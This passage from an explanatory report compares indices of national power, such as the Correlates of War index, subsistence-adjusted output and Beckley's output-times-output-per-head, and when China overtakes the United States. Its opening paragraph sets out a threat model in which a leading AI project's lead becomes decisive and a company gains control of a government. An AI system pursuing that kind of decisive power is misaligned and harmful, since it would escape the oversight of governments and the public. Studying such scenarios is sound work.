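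The correction matters most if the leader gets most of its ideas from public research, which helps everybody equally. If all projects kept all their ideas to themselves, the others would stay a fixed time behind the leader while the leader's lead in discoveries grew. Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive. He also stressed that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might gain control of one through lobbying and other political activity. A contest function that compares the company's capability with the state's would not account for this.

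### Measured shares of national power

The Correlates of War project's index averages a country's shares of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. Three of the six are counts of people and two are measures of heavy industry, so a large industrialising country scores highly even if its technology is behind. Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability* lists 2007 scores of 19.9% for China and 14.2% for the United States.

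Fisunoglu and colleagues compare this index with three others for the period since 1980. The first is total output, adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. The second subtracts what the population needs for subsistence, on the grounds that a country cannot spend that part of its output on weapons. It counts half the output of a country with twice the subsistence income, and 95% for a country with twenty times that income. The third multiplies output by a score for political capacity, based on life expectancy and how close a government comes to collecting as much tax as it could.

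The Soviet Union appears strong on the Correlates of War index in the 1980s because it spent so much on its military. It was far weaker than the United States on the other three measures, and Fisunoglu and colleagues take its collapse as evidence that those measures are right. They also criticise the index because its scores change when countries enter or leave the data.

In *The Power of Nations*, Michael Beckley argues that total output is also misleading, because it ignores a country's liabilities, such as the cost of supporting a large population. According to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of his book, he approximates net power by multiplying output by output per head, which equals output squared divided by population. Between countries of equal population, this gives the same weights as the ratio form with d at 2, so it makes the distribution more unequal in the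 same way.

China has roughly four times as many people as the United States. If the two countries had the same total output, China would score a quarter as high on Beckley's index, and it would need twice the American output to match the American score.

| Measure | When China passes the United States |
|---|---|
| Correlates of War index | 1995 |
| Total output, adjusted for prices | Around 2015 |
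| Output weighted by political capacity | Close to parity around 2019 |
| Output times output per head | When its output is about twice as large |

Forecasts that use broader measures can put the date even later. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) find that Chinese capabilities pass American ones before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. The choice of index can therefore move the date by almost half a century.

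Other findings depend less on the index. Fisunoglu and colleagues find that the four largest countries together have held more than half of the world's material resources since 1900. But the main challenger to the United States changed from the Soviet Union to China within a few decades. In recent decades, no single country has come close to half of the world total on either the Correlates of War index or output, so a broad enough coalition could still outmatch any one country.

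The evidence for preferring one index to another is thin. The Gulf War supports measures like Beckley's, which give more weight to productivity than to numbers. Fisunoglu and colleagues give a counterexample, North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its population effectively. They reject the Correlates of War index partly because it shows China overtaking the United States in 1995, which few people would accept, but this tests the index against opinions about who is powerful rather than against who got their way.
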